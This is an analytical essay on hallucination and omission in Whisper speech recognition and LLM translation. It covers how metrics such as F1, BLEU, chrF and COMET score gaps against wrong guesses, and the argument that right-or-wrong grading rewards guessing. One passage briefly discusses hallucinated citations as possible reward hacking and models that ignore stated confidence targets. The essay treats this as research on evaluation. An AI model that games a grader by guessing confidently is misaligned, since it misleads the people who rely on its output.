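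The sound can still influence what the model invents. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) gives examples in which a barking dog became "dog, dog, dog, dog" and a car horn became "the train is coming up", but a jackhammer became "thank you".

Evidence also suggests that the decoder isn't solely responsible. Aparin and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the encoder's internal activity, which is computed before the decoder writes anything. On large-v3, the classifiers scored an average of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, at predicting which non-speech clips would yield text that passed Whisper's filters. But the decoder clearly matters too. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) cut large-v3's hallucinations on city noise to 24.10% by switching off a few components of the decoder. Aparin and colleagues put the original rate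 at 95.98%.

### Why published rates disagree

Some researchers count only outputs that contain words as hallucinations, while others count any output, even a lone full stop. According to Zolkepli, this choice can change a model's reported rate more than tenfold on the same recordings. In Zolkepli's own results, the effect is much smaller for OpenAI's models. The largest gap is for turbo on room tone, where the rate is 59.5% if only words count and 100% if any output counts.

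Filters can make a bigger difference. Whisper calculates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and the software around it can discard text based on that probability. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala discarded text whenever it was above 0.6. Aparin and colleagues used a stricter condition from Whisper's original code, which discards text only if the model's confidence in it is also low. The average log-probability of the tokens must be below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability below about 0.37. Both papers used UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise.

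| Text counts as a hallucination unless | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| the no-speech probability is high | 12.33% | 76.08% |
| the no-speech probability is high and confidence in the text is low | 67.09% | 95.98% |

For the small model, the rate differs more than fivefold between the two set-ups on the same recordings. If the set-ups were otherwise alike, the model gave a high probability that nobody was speaking in over half the clips but still wrote text for them with fair confidence. The second condition is presumably meant to keep real speech from being discarded, but it also lets through invented text that the model wrote with confidence.

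The rate also depends on the threshold. With the simpler filter, Whisper medium's average rate over three collections was 13.08% at a threshold of 0.4 and 42.75% at 0.7.

The type of recording matters even more. Zolkepli searched 8,000 clips from each of several collections for two signs of failure: words where a voice detector found no speech, and runs of at least six repeated tokens. At least one of these appeared in 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of YouTube soundtracks, and in 0.01% of clips from a curated set of read speech. GigaSpeech also draws on YouTube, along with podcasts, but its rate was only 0.41% because its makers cut the clips to the parts where someone is talking. A developer who tests only on clean recordings could easily conclude that hallucination is negligible.

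This helps explain why the best-known early figure, about 1%, is so low. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper from AphasiaBank, a speech collection for research on the language disorder aphasia. As Zolkepli recounts, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, for example because they described violence or implied a false authority. They were more common for speakers with longer pauses, which are a symptom of aphasia.

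*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* then tested Whisper on sounds with no speech at all, rather than on speech with pauses. Besides the 40.3% rate mentioned earlier, it found that certain hallucinations kept recurring, and it collected them in a "bag of hallucinations" so that software can delete them from finished transcripts.

### Getting stuck in a loop

Whisper's other characteristic failure is repetition. Zolkepli tested this on 1,440 clips in which a word or phrase occurred a known number of times, dividing the number of repeats in each transcript by the number in the audio. The 95th percentile of this ratio was 1.00 for large-v3, 18.3 for turbo, and 73.3 for the Malay model based on turbo. This means that in one clip out of twenty, turbo's transcript had at least 18 times as many repeats as the audio.

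A few clips on which a model gets stuck in a loop can greatly raise its overall word error rate. The Malay model's rate on everyday speech was 60.7%, but it fell to 33.9% without the roughly 1% of clips that contained a run of six or more repeated tokens. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to how the model performs on a typical clip.

Repetition is probably another case, like the copied sentences, of a decoder building on its own output, because each repeat makes another more likely. The audio alone doesn't determine when repetition occurs, since turbo looped only 17.2% of the time on recordings that had made large-v3 loop.

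### Invention in translation

Research on hallucination in machine translation began with small changes to the source. Lee and colleagues (2018) showed that inserting a single extra token could make a neural system produce a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Raunak and colleagues (2021) linked this fragility to sentences the model had memorised in training. Guerreiro and colleagues (2023) sorted such failures into repetitive output and output that was strongly or fully detached from the source.

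Language models have introduced a kind of unfounded text that is much harder to notice. Vasileva and Sim (2026), in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, describe translations that are fluent and largely correct but contain a few words with no basis in the source. In one example, an English sentence mentions "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" without naming the country, and the Dutch translation adds that the programme is North Korea's. The addition may well be true, but it is also consistent with the model's prior, since many similar sentences are about North Korea. Translators' comments identified additions in 22 of 197 English–Italian segments. The set was assembled to study such cases, so this is not an estimate of how often they occur in general.

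Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, found far more drastic hallucinations in languages with little training data. They tested commercial systems on sentences about the pandemic in 36 languages. The language models included versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude, some of them small or older. Hallucinations were prevalent for Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages, and in many cases a model's translations of the entire set of medical conversations were hallucinated.

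The source text in these tests was clean, but for a model that can barely read Dinka it is much like noisy input, because it gives the model little reason to prefer one translation over another. Some of the results show the model relying on its prior. A Kanuri sentence about face masks in Panama came out as a passage about the Panama Papers, the leaked documents on hidden wealth. The model seems to have picked up one word and supplied its most familiar context. In Nigerian Fulfulde, "since you have a fever" became "Prepare your mat, we are about to pray." A Dinka sentence about antiseptic soap became an instruction to kill people.

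Bansal and colleagues asked four people to compare some translations with English references. The lowest category covered hallucinations as well as incomprehensible and dangerously misleading output, and the study doesn't give a separate hallucination rate. The four raters put between 38.1% and 59.5% of the same 42 Gemini translations from Dinka in that category. The share was 7.1% for Lingala, and no rater put it above 2.4% for Hindi. Many of the worst translations were in fluent English, so a doctor who couldn't read the source would have had little warning that they were wrong.

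### When the output leaves something out instead

A translation system can also fail in the opposite way, by silently omitting part of the source. Ott and colleagues note that models can learn both failures from training data collected from the web, because some translations cover only part of the source and others contain information that the source lacks.

The way a system searches for its output can also affect whether it translates a noisy phrase or omits it. Suppose noise covers a phrase in the middle of a sentence. The decoder assigns a probability of 0.9 to there being something to translate, but spreads this over many possible wordings. The most probable wording has four tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, or 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06 in total. Skipping the phrase has a probability of 0.1. A search for the most probable complete output therefore omits the phrase, even though all the possible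 wordings together are nine times as probable as skipping it.

Many systems, including the ones that Ott and colleagues studied, adjust for length by averaging the log-probability over the tokens. If the rest of the sentence has six tokens, each with probability 1, the geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.76 with the guessed phrase and 0.68 without it, so the version with the guess now scores higher. The same model can therefore invent a phrase or drop one on the same noisy input, depending on whether it adjusts for length, a setting the reader never sees.

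Measurements of omission in translation are scarcer than examples of invention. Bansal and colleagues found a rough pattern, though they give no counts. Models tended to invent whole sentences when they could hardly read the language, as with Dinka and Kanuri. With Lingala and Oromo, which the models handled somewhat better, the translations were often partly right, with some information mistranslated or missing. This suggests that omission is more of a danger when a model can partly read the source. It is also harder to spot in such cases because the rest of the translation is sound.

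Content filters account for some of the missing output, as they did with the medieval Latin. OpenAI's filters blocked 34% of GPT-5.4-mini's translations from Dinka, and it is unclear whether they misfired or caught hateful text that the model had invented.

In speech recognition, training seems to matter most in whether a model invents text or misses speech. Under the simpler filter at its default setting, large-v3 rejected only 0.04% of clips of clear read English, so its errors on doubtful audio are mostly invented text. Models trained to stay silent on noise can miss real speech instead. Across the five models that Zolkepli compared, those that wrote less over non-speech also tended to recover fewer of the phrases actually spoken, with a correlation of 0.63, though five models are too few to show a general rule.

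A model that tends to omit speech can also write too much. The Malay model based on turbo left out the speech entirely in 58.0% of the clips with repeated words, but in some of the others it wrote more than seventy times as many repeats as the speaker had said.

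## Measuring a system that may leave segments out

A recogniser can miss speech or write too much, so a single error rate describes it poorly. Any system that can withhold output needs at least two numbers, coverage and risk. A small example shows how these numbers behave and how a summary of them can mislead.

### Ten segments and their curve

Suppose a system translates a damaged recording of ten segments, and someone with a clean copy marks each guess right or wrong. The table lists the segments from the highest confidence score to the lowest. Each row gives the risk if the system releases that segment and all those above it.

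| Segments released | Confidence of the last one | That guess is | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | right | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.92 | right | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.85 | wrong | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.80 | right | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.70 | right | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.29 |
| 8 | 0.50 | right | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.20 | wrong | 0.40 |

Plotting the last column against coverage, from 0.1 to 1.0, gives the risk-coverage curve, which zigzags. If the developer raises the threshold so that the system releases four segments instead of six, the risk rises from 0.17 to 0.25, because the system withholds two correct guesses and keeps the wrong one in fourth place. The curve would be much smoother with thousands of segments, but a stricter threshold would still lower the risk only where the score ranks the guesses well.

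The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* defines this area as the integral of risk over coverage from 0 to 1. For ten segments, it is roughly the mean of the risk column, which is 0.19. Lower is better. A random score would average 0.40, since a random selection has the same expected risk as the whole set. A perfect score, which ranks all four errors last, would get 0.11.

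Errors near the top of the list add more to the area because they count towards every later row. The wrong guess in fourth place accounts for 0.11 of the 0.19, and the one in tenth place for 0.01. The area also weights every level of coverage equally, including levels that nobody would use. For example, the first row matters little to a clinic that would never accept a translation with nine segments missing.

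### Different scores, different settings

The next table compares five threshold settings. F1, a common measure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column shows a score that adds one point for each correct segment and subtracts four for each wrong one, with no penalty for omitted segments.

| Released | Precision | Recall | F1 | Right − 4 × wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 3 |
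| 4 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.43 | −1 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | −2 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −10 |

Of the ten possible settings, releasing eight segments gives the best F1, and releasing three gives the best score in the last column. A developer who tunes for F1 would therefore ship a system that is worse than releasing nothing for a reader who loses four points for each error.

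Chow's rule doesn't give the best setting here either. A loss of 4 implies a threshold of 0.8, which releases four segments and scores −1. If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, each released segment with confidence p would add 5p − 4 on average, for an expected total of 2.1. The actual score is lower because the fourth guess, which had a confidence of 0.85, was wrong.

That one overconfident guess isn't much evidence against the score. Even if the probabilities were perfectly accurate, at least one of the top four guesses would be wrong about a third of the time (1 − 0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.85 ≈ 0.33). If guesses at 0.85 were wrong far more than 15% of the time over hundreds of segments, the developer would need to recalibrate the score. Moving the threshold to 0.87 because it works best on these ten would fit it to chance, so a developer should choose the threshold on one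 set of recordings and report results on another.

### The threshold hidden in F1

Like a stated loss, F1 implies a threshold, though few people who report it mention what it is. With N segments, R of them released and C of those right, precision is C/R and recall is C/N, so

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2C / (R + N)

Let F be the highest F1 that any choice of segments can reach. Then 2C / (R + N) ≤ F for every choice, which rearranges to

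2C − F × R ≤ F × N

The two sides are equal only for the best choice. Since F × N is fixed, the best choice is whichever makes 2C − F × R largest. Releasing one more segment, with probability p of being right, adds 2p to the first term on average and F to the second. It is therefore worth releasing if

p > F / 2

In the example, F is 0.67 and the threshold is 0.33, so the system releases the eighth segment, which has a confidence score of 0.50, but not the ninth, which has a score of 0.30. A developer who doesn't yet know which guesses are right can estimate F from the confidence scores by replacing C with the sum of the released segments' scores. In the example, this estimate gives a best F1 of 0.69 and a threshold of 0.34, so the system releases the same eight segments.

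F1 can't exceed 1, so its threshold can't exceed 0.5. Someone who maximises F1 therefore releases every guess that is more likely right than wrong, however much harm an error would do. Under Chow's rule, a threshold of F/2 corresponds to a loss of F/(2 − F). In the example this loss is 0.5, which means an error does half as much harm as a right output does good, whereas the loss for the muffled dose was 20.

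The threshold also falls as the input gets worse. On a recording so noisy that the best F1 is 0.4, the threshold is 0.2, so the system would print guesses that have nearly a four-in-five chance of being wrong. This is probably the best reason not to use F1 to tune a system for noisy input.

A weighted version, F0.5, gives more weight to precision. Its formula is 1.25C / (R + 0.25N), and the same derivation gives a threshold of F/1.25, where F is now the best F0.5. In the example, F0.5 is highest, at 0.74, when the system releases six segments. But the threshold still can't go above 0.8, and it still falls as the recording gets worse. A stated loss has neither problem, and readers can see it and object to it.

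### Comparing systems at the same coverage

Three simpler rates are common in published comparisons: the share of all segments that are right (accuracy, which is the same as recall here), the share of all segments that are wrong (the error rate), and the share of released segments that are right (precision). *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* points out that each rate over all segments implicitly assigns a value to abstention. Accuracy treats a gap like an error, and the error rate treats it like a right answer. Subtracting the error rate from accuracy scores a gap midway between an error and a right answer. Precision ignores gaps, so it doesn't penalize a system for leaving many.

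In the ten-segment example, accuracy is 0.60 whether the system releases eight segments or ten, so the two extra errors don't affect it. The error rate is lowest when the system releases nothing. Withholding four segments at random would lower the expected number of errors from 4 to 2.4, even if the system couldn't tell right guesses from wrong ones. Precision is perfect if the system releases only one segment and it is correct.

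To illustrate the problem, the paper compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. As a share of all questions, the first model has the lower error rate (0.05% against 8%), but the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%). Neither figure shows which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about.

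Comparing both systems at matched coverage fixes this. Suppose a rival system uses its own rule to leave segments out of the ten-segment recording, and releases five, of which four are right. Compared with the original system, which released eight, the rival has better precision (0.80 against 0.75) but worse accuracy (0.40 against 0.60). If the original system's threshold is raised until it also releases five, it gets four right too. The two systems then have the same precision and accuracy, so the earlier differences came entirely from how many segments each one released.

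When two systems have equal coverage, any difference in risk must come from better guesses or a better choice of which guesses to withhold. Matching their coverage requires at least one of them to have an adjustable threshold. Risk-coverage curves can cross, so the system with lower risk at one coverage may have higher risk at another. The comparison should therefore use a coverage at which somebody would run the system in practice.

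A system can release the right number of segments but choose some of the wrong ones. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to attempt a question or pass it to a stronger system. One model, trained to imitate explanations written by a stronger model, attempted 82.4% of maths questions, very close to the 81.8% it could solve, but only 79.0% of its decisions were correct. If it had attempted the same share of questions at random, about 71% of its decisions would have been correct. A version trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, reached 87.8%.

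Moon applied matched coverage to the abstentions of small open models. Moon compared each batch of questions a model declined with the same number of questions on which the model gave itself the lowest chance of being right. The models' own choices discarded about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than declining those low-rated questions would have. Against another self-assessment, which asked the model before it answered whether it knew the answer, the models' own choices looked better by about 6 per 100, though that difference could be chance. The results also changed with the grading method, so they are weak evidence about these models, but they show that coverage alone can hide a poor choice of what to leave out.

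### Separating the score from the predictor

The area under a risk-coverage curve depends both on how often the guesses are right and on how well the confidence score ranks them. A better translator that gets nine segments in ten right but assigns its confidence at random has an expected area of 0.10. That is better than the 0.11 that the ten-segment system would get from a perfect ranking, even though the translator's confidence score is useless.

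Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*, compare two predictors, each with a confidence score, using precision-recall curves, where a larger area is better. One predictor is right on 6 of 10 inputs and the other on 9 of 10, yet their areas are almost identical, at 0.863 and 0.865. Random confidence scores would give an average area of about 0.64 for the weaker predictor and 0.91 for the stronger one, so the weaker predictor's confidence score is better than chance and the stronger one's is worse.

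An earlier measure, by Xin, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *The Art of Abstention*, counts the pairs in which a wrong guess has a higher confidence than a right one, and divides by the square of the number of inputs. Both of Gu and Hopkins's examples have 7 such pairs, so both get 7/100. Gu and Hopkins divide instead by the number of pairs that could possibly be in the wrong order. If c of the n guesses are right and m pairs are in the wrong order, their measure, refinement, is

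refinement = 1 − m / (c × (n − c))

Refinement is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 on average for a random one and 0 for the worst possible. In the ten-segment example, the wrong guess in fourth place ranks above three right ones and the one in seventh place ranks above one. That puts 4 of the 24 pairs of right and wrong guesses in the wrong order, so refinement is 1 − 4/24 ≈ 0.83. The weaker predictor's score has a refinement of 1 − 7/24 ≈ 0.71 and the stronger predictor's has 1 − 7/9 ≈ 0.22, which separates them clearly.

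The refinement metric that Gu and Hopkins present as new is identical to AUROC when no two scores tie. AUROC is a standard measure of how well a score separates two groups. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right guess has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Papers that report AUROC for a confidence score have therefore already removed the effect of having more right guesses overall.

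Gu and Hopkins tested six tasks in which a model assigns labels to text, with ten training runs for each. The baseline score was the probability of the most likely label. Running the model 30 times with random parts of the network switched off, and using the average or the spread of the results, gave better refinement than the baseline between 62% and 85% of the time. Every method varied considerably between training runs, so a single run could easily have ranked them in the wrong order. Gu and Hopkins didn't test text generation or input unlike the training data, both of which matter for noisy translation.

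Refinement is enough for comparing two systems that make the same guesses and differ only in their scores. When training also changes the guesses, Gu and Hopkins recommend reporting the area too, because a system may rank its guesses better but make worse guesses. In an extreme case, Yang and colleagues trained models directly on labels for which problems the models could and couldn't solve. The models kept, on average, only 33.7% of their original performance in maths, so the labels no longer matched what they could solve.

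Refinement depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration. Halving every confidence in the ten-segment example leaves refinement at 0.83, but a system with a fixed threshold of 0.8 would then release nothing. A system that gave every segment a confidence of 0.60 would be perfectly calibrated, because six in ten are right, but it couldn't use those scores to choose which segments to release. A developer who wants to set a threshold by Chow's rule therefore has to check both ranking and calibration.

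### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Right-or-wrong grading gives a blank the same score as an error, and some answer always has a chance of being right, so abstaining is never the best option. Kalai and colleagues prove this for any beliefs the test-taker may have. In the ten-segment example, printing the tenth guess would raise the system's expected score under this grading, even at a confidence of 0.20.

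They also examined ten influential benchmarks for language models and found that nine grade answers as either right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer with factual errors. Translation metrics such as BLEU and COMET give partial credit, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them.

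*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions, and the results show how much a right-or-wrong score can leave out.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini is more accurate, but GPT-5-mini scores better with any loss above about 0.08 per error. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Abstaining had therefore reduced its right answers by about 6 percentage points and its wrong answers by about 56, which is a very good trade for almost any reader.

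Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each error. This reverses Chow's rule by deriving the loss from the threshold. A target of 0.8 gives a penalty of 4, as in the last column of the earlier table, and a target of 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading. Penalties for errors are an old idea, but Kalai and colleagues add that the test-taker should be told the penalty and that existing mainstream benchmarks should adopt it, because a few specialised tests can't outweigh the rest. If the target is stated, one model can be best at every target by adjusting how often it abstains. Without that information, a model that suits one target will generally abstain too rarely or too often for another.

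The *Nature* paper tested whether this would change which methods a developer adopts. The method it tested asked a model the same question twice and released the answer only if the model judged the two responses consistent. Under ordinary grading, the method lowered the accuracy of all four models, from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised all four models' scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini. It also helped when the stated penalty was 0, but there it picked the better of the two responses instead of abstaining, so that result isn't quite comparable with the others.

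### Replies to the proposal

Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, objects on commercial grounds. He argues that the change could greatly increase computing costs and that users would soon abandon a chatbot that admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, according to Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease*. His claim about users is a prediction, not a finding. If he is right, a score can reflect those users' dislike of gaps by penalizing each one, but a clinic would still have no reason to accept invented doses.

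*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues blame both missing knowledge and bad incentives but don't separate the two empirically. The distinction matters for noisy input because a penalty can discourage a system from printing a guess that it rates at 0.3, but does nothing directly about guesses that it rates at 0.9 and usually gets wrong, like many of Whisper's tokens in the heaviest noise.

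Some evidence suggests that incentives can nonetheless change behaviour. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models can learn to vary how often they refuse according to their confidence, and that small models can match frontier models in calibration. Among several frontier models, higher accuracy didn't go with fewer hallucinations or better calibration, which supports measuring each separately.

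Whether current models follow a stated target is much less clear. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained more as the instructed threshold rose, but it weighted its own confidence only about two-thirds as heavily as the threshold. Wang and colleagues told models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer, and saw almost no change. Moon found that when the prompt stated a target but didn't explicitly offer "I abstain" as a reply, raising the target lowered abstention by 5.5 percentage points. Moon also found that, for up to 40% of the questions put to one model, its pattern of answers and refusals was inconsistent with any fixed estimate of its chance of being right.

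A test can reward a skill that models still lack, so these failures don't refute the proposal. But a low score may reflect a failure to follow the rule as well as a lack of knowledge. Moon therefore recommends reporting how often a model abstains, whether its decisions change with the target, and which questions it answers. A translation system avoids this problem if its threshold is outside the model, because ordinary software applies the target. Its developer can still use the penalty t/(1 − t) and report scores at several values of t.

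The *Nature* paper acknowledges that real users rarely state a threshold, and that classifying every response as right, wrong or an abstention is a simplification. The simplification is serious for translation because a segment can be partly right, and a guess flagged as uncertain fits none of the three categories.

### Should recall count what nobody could recover?

Suppose the noise over the last two of the ten segments is so loud that no listener could make out the words. With eight segments released, recall is 6/10 = 0.60 if the denominator includes those two and 6/8 = 0.75 if it doesn't. When several systems are compared on the same recording, this choice rescales every recall by the same factor, so it can't change their ranking as long as no system gets credit for a lucky guess on the inaudible segments. The choice matters a great deal across recordings, because if inaudible segments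 count, a system that recovers everything audible from a badly damaged tape could have a lower recall than a mediocre system on a clean one.

For the reader, the full count is the right one, because a patient who receives six of ten instructions has missed four, even if two of those were inaudible. For a developer deciding what to improve, a denominator of eight is more informative, because no change to the model could recover the two inaudible instructions. It makes sense to report both figures.

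Lucky guesses need separate treatment. If someone added noise to an intact recording on purpose, the original words are known, and a system that guesses at random whether a hidden word was "before" or "after" will be right half the time. Counting those correct guesses towards recall rewards the guessing that Kalai and colleagues object to. Counting them while leaving the lost segments out of the denominator is worse, because recall could then exceed 1. A cleaner approach is to leave these segments out of both the numerator and the denominator and report how often the system printed an unflagged guess for them. That would also catch a system that fills in "Monday" wherever a cough hides a word, even if it is nearly always right.

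Deciding which segments belong in this group is the hard part. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) distinguishes questions that are unanswerable in principle from those that a particular model cannot answer, such as questions about events after its training. A segment that nobody could recover corresponds to the first kind. Medieval shorthand that a general recogniser cannot read belongs with the second, so it should stay in the denominator. If developers could remove whatever their own system failed to read, each failure would raise its recall.

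Human listeners can provide an outside standard for which segments are recoverable, but their judgments depend on who they are and what they know. A nurse who has seen the prescription may hear "fifteen" where a stranger hears only noise. Anyone reporting recall on recoverable segments therefore needs to note who judged them and how much context the listeners had.

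## How translation metrics score a gap against a wrong guess

So far, someone with a clean copy has marked each segment right or wrong. Translation developers more often use automatic metrics, which compare a system's output with a reference and return a score. Most of these metrics were not designed for output with gaps, but they give a gap some score anyway. That score determines how likely a guess must be to be right before guessing pays:

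break-even chance = (score with a gap − score with a wrong guess) / (score with a right guess − score with a wrong guess)

This is the bar from Chow's rule, with the metric's scores in place of the reader's values.

### One unreadable word in ten

Suppose the reference translation of a voice message is "Please take these tablets before lunch and call our clinic", and noise hides the word for "before". The system translates the other nine words exactly as in the reference. For the hidden word, it can write "before", wrongly write "after", silently leave the word out, or print the marker "[...]".

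BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, counts n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Let pₙ be the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference, c the length of the output and r the length of the reference. Then:

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

BP is the brevity penalty. As Banerjee and Lavie (2005) point out in *METEOR*, BLEU does not measure recall directly. This penalty is therefore all that stops a system from printing only the words it is sure of.

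With "after", 9 of the 10 words match, along with 7 of the 9 pairs, 5 of the 8 triples and 3 of the 7 four-word runs. The score is

(9/10 × 7/9 × 5/8 × 3/7)^(1/4) ≈ 0.658

If the system omits the word, the shares are 9/9, 7/8, 5/7 and 3/6, and their geometric mean is 0.748. The brevity penalty is e^(1 − 10/9) ≈ 0.895, which lowers the score to about 0.669. A right guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0.658, so the break-even chance of being right is (0.669 − 0.658) / (1 − 0.658), or about 3%. In terms of Chow's rule, BLEU's penalty for a wrong word, relative to omitting it, is about a thirtieth of its reward for a right one.

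Marking a gap with "[...]" gives a lower BLEU score than leaving it unmarked, so a developer who tunes for BLEU and must leave a gap has a reason to hide it. BLEU counts the marker as a wrong word, which gives a score of 0.658. A guess scores the same if it is wrong and higher if it is right, so marking the gap never scores better than guessing. If the software splits the brackets from the dots, the marker counts as three wrong words and the score drops to 0.531.

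These figures assume a single reference, no repeated words, and a wrong guess that appears nowhere in the reference and changes nothing else in the sentence. They also depend on where the gap is. If the unreadable word comes last, it belongs to fewer n-grams, and the break-even chance rises to about 12%.

BLEU was also meant for whole test sets, where it adds up the counts from all sentences before applying the formula, so whether a guess improves the expected score can depend on the length of the system's other translations. If every sentence in the set had the same kind of damage, the break-even chance would still be about 3%. But if the system's other sentences are longer than their references, the set as a whole may not incur the brevity penalty. Without that penalty, the omission in the example scores 0.748 and the break-even chance is about 26%.

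### Metrics that give recall more weight

METEOR matches the output's words to the reference's, allowing for shared stems and synonyms. With P and R as precision and recall in the word-overlap sense,

METEOR = 10PR / (R + 9P) × (1 − 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³)

The first part is an average of precision and recall, weighted heavily towards recall. The second lowers the score when the matched words are scattered across many chunks, which are runs of words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts. A wrong or missing word in the middle of a run splits it into two chunks.

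chrF compares runs of characters instead of words, usually of one to six characters. P and R are the average precision and recall over those six lengths, and

chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

The usual β of 2 gives recall more weight than precision. The score depends on spelling, so the figures below assume that every word and the marker each have five characters, that spaces don't count, and that the wrong word shares no letters with the right one.

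Word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition, is the simplest of the four. It counts substituted words S, deleted words D and inserted words I, and divides by the number of words N in the reference:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

| Output for the fifth word | BLEU | METEOR | chrF (β = 2) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right guess | 1 | 0.9995 | 1 | 0% |
| Wrong guess | 0.658 | 0.895 | 0.841 | 10% |
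| Silent omission | 0.669 | 0.904 | 0.859 | 10% |
| Marker, counted as one word | 0.658 | 0.895 | 0.841 | 10% |
| Break-even chance against omission | 3% | 9% | 11% | 0% |

Under word error rate, a one-word guess never scores worse than a gap, because a substitution and a deletion each count as one error. A guess scores worse only if it has more words than the speech it replaces. Two wrong words in place of one count as a substitution and an insertion, which adds 20% to the error rate for a ten-word reference.

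chrF's break-even chance is low in large part because it weights recall more than precision. With equal weights (β = 1), the break-even chance would be 29% instead of 11%. chrF can also give partial credit for a dangerous mistake. "Fifty" and "fifteen" share their first four letters, so writing one for the other lowers the score less than writing an unrelated word.

Good evidence supported favouring recall. Banerjee and Lavie compared metrics with human ratings of seven systems translating Chinese into English. Word precision alone had a correlation of 0.752 with the ratings, BLEU 0.817 and recall alone 0.941. In *CHRF deconstructed*, Popović (2016) tried eleven values of β on 20 sets of translations, and scores with β = 2 agreed best with human rankings. Their average rank correlation was 0.370, against 0.365 for β = 1 and 0.347 for β = 1/2, which favours precision.

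But these raters were judging ordinary systems, which normally attempt the whole of a readable text. In their output, missing content is usually a sign of a poor translation. The raters had little chance to compare a deliberate gap with a wrong guess, so we can't infer from the correlations how a patient would weigh a gap against a wrong instruction.

### COMET and the empty line

Newer metrics are neural networks. COMET, one of the most widely used, takes the source, the output and a reference, and predicts the score a human rater would give. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that COMET gave a positive score to an empty line, which BLEU would score 0.

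They compared the empty lines with real translations from an online system and with fluent human-written sentences unrelated to the source. The last column below uses the online system's average as the score for a right guess and the unrelated sentences' average as the score for a wrong one. This is only a rough guide, since the online system's translations include mistakes.

| Direction | Real translation | Empty line | Fluent but unrelated | Break-even chance |
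|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.837 | 0.335 | 0.373 | 0% |
| English to Chinese | 0.862 | 0.392 | 0.434 | 0% |
| German to English | 0.855 | 0.353 | 0.334 | 4% |
| Chinese to English | 0.803 | 0.374 | 0.350 | 5% |

COMET thus gives nothing at all about the same score as a complete hallucination. Translating out of English, the hallucination does slightly better, so a system can't raise its expected score by withholding a sentence. A version of COMET that needs no reference was kinder to gaps in translations into English. From German, it gave empty lines an average of 0.537 and unrelated sentences 0.447, for a break-even chance of about 26%. From Chinese, the averages were 0.467 and 0.391, for a break-even chance of about 19%. (Metrics of this kind can also serve as confidence scores, a use taken up in the next section.)

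Zouhar and colleagues also counted how often an empty line scored higher than the real translation of the same source. This happened for 21 of 12,861 segments with the standard version of the metric and 25 with the reference-free version. Eight of those 25 were German-to-English, which had only 550 segments. Zouhar and colleagues treat these cases as a fault in the metric, but some of the translations may have been badly misleading, in which case the empty line should score higher.

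They recommend setting the score of every empty output to 0 before averaging, because human raters are told to give 0 when no meaning survives. This would also fix another problem they raise, that an empty line's score varies with the source. The rule makes sense for a system that crashed or skipped a line by mistake, but it makes scoring worse for one that abstains on purpose, since an unrelated sentence would still get 0.33 to 0.43 while a gap would get 0.

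### Invented text and nonsense

Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, ran a similar test on metrics entered in that year's competition at WMT, the main machine translation conference. Their Japanese-to-Chinese test had 10 punctuation marks, 10 words, 10 phrases and 10 segments of a sentence or more. Half of the experiment paired source text with an empty output, and the other half paired an empty source and reference with output text.

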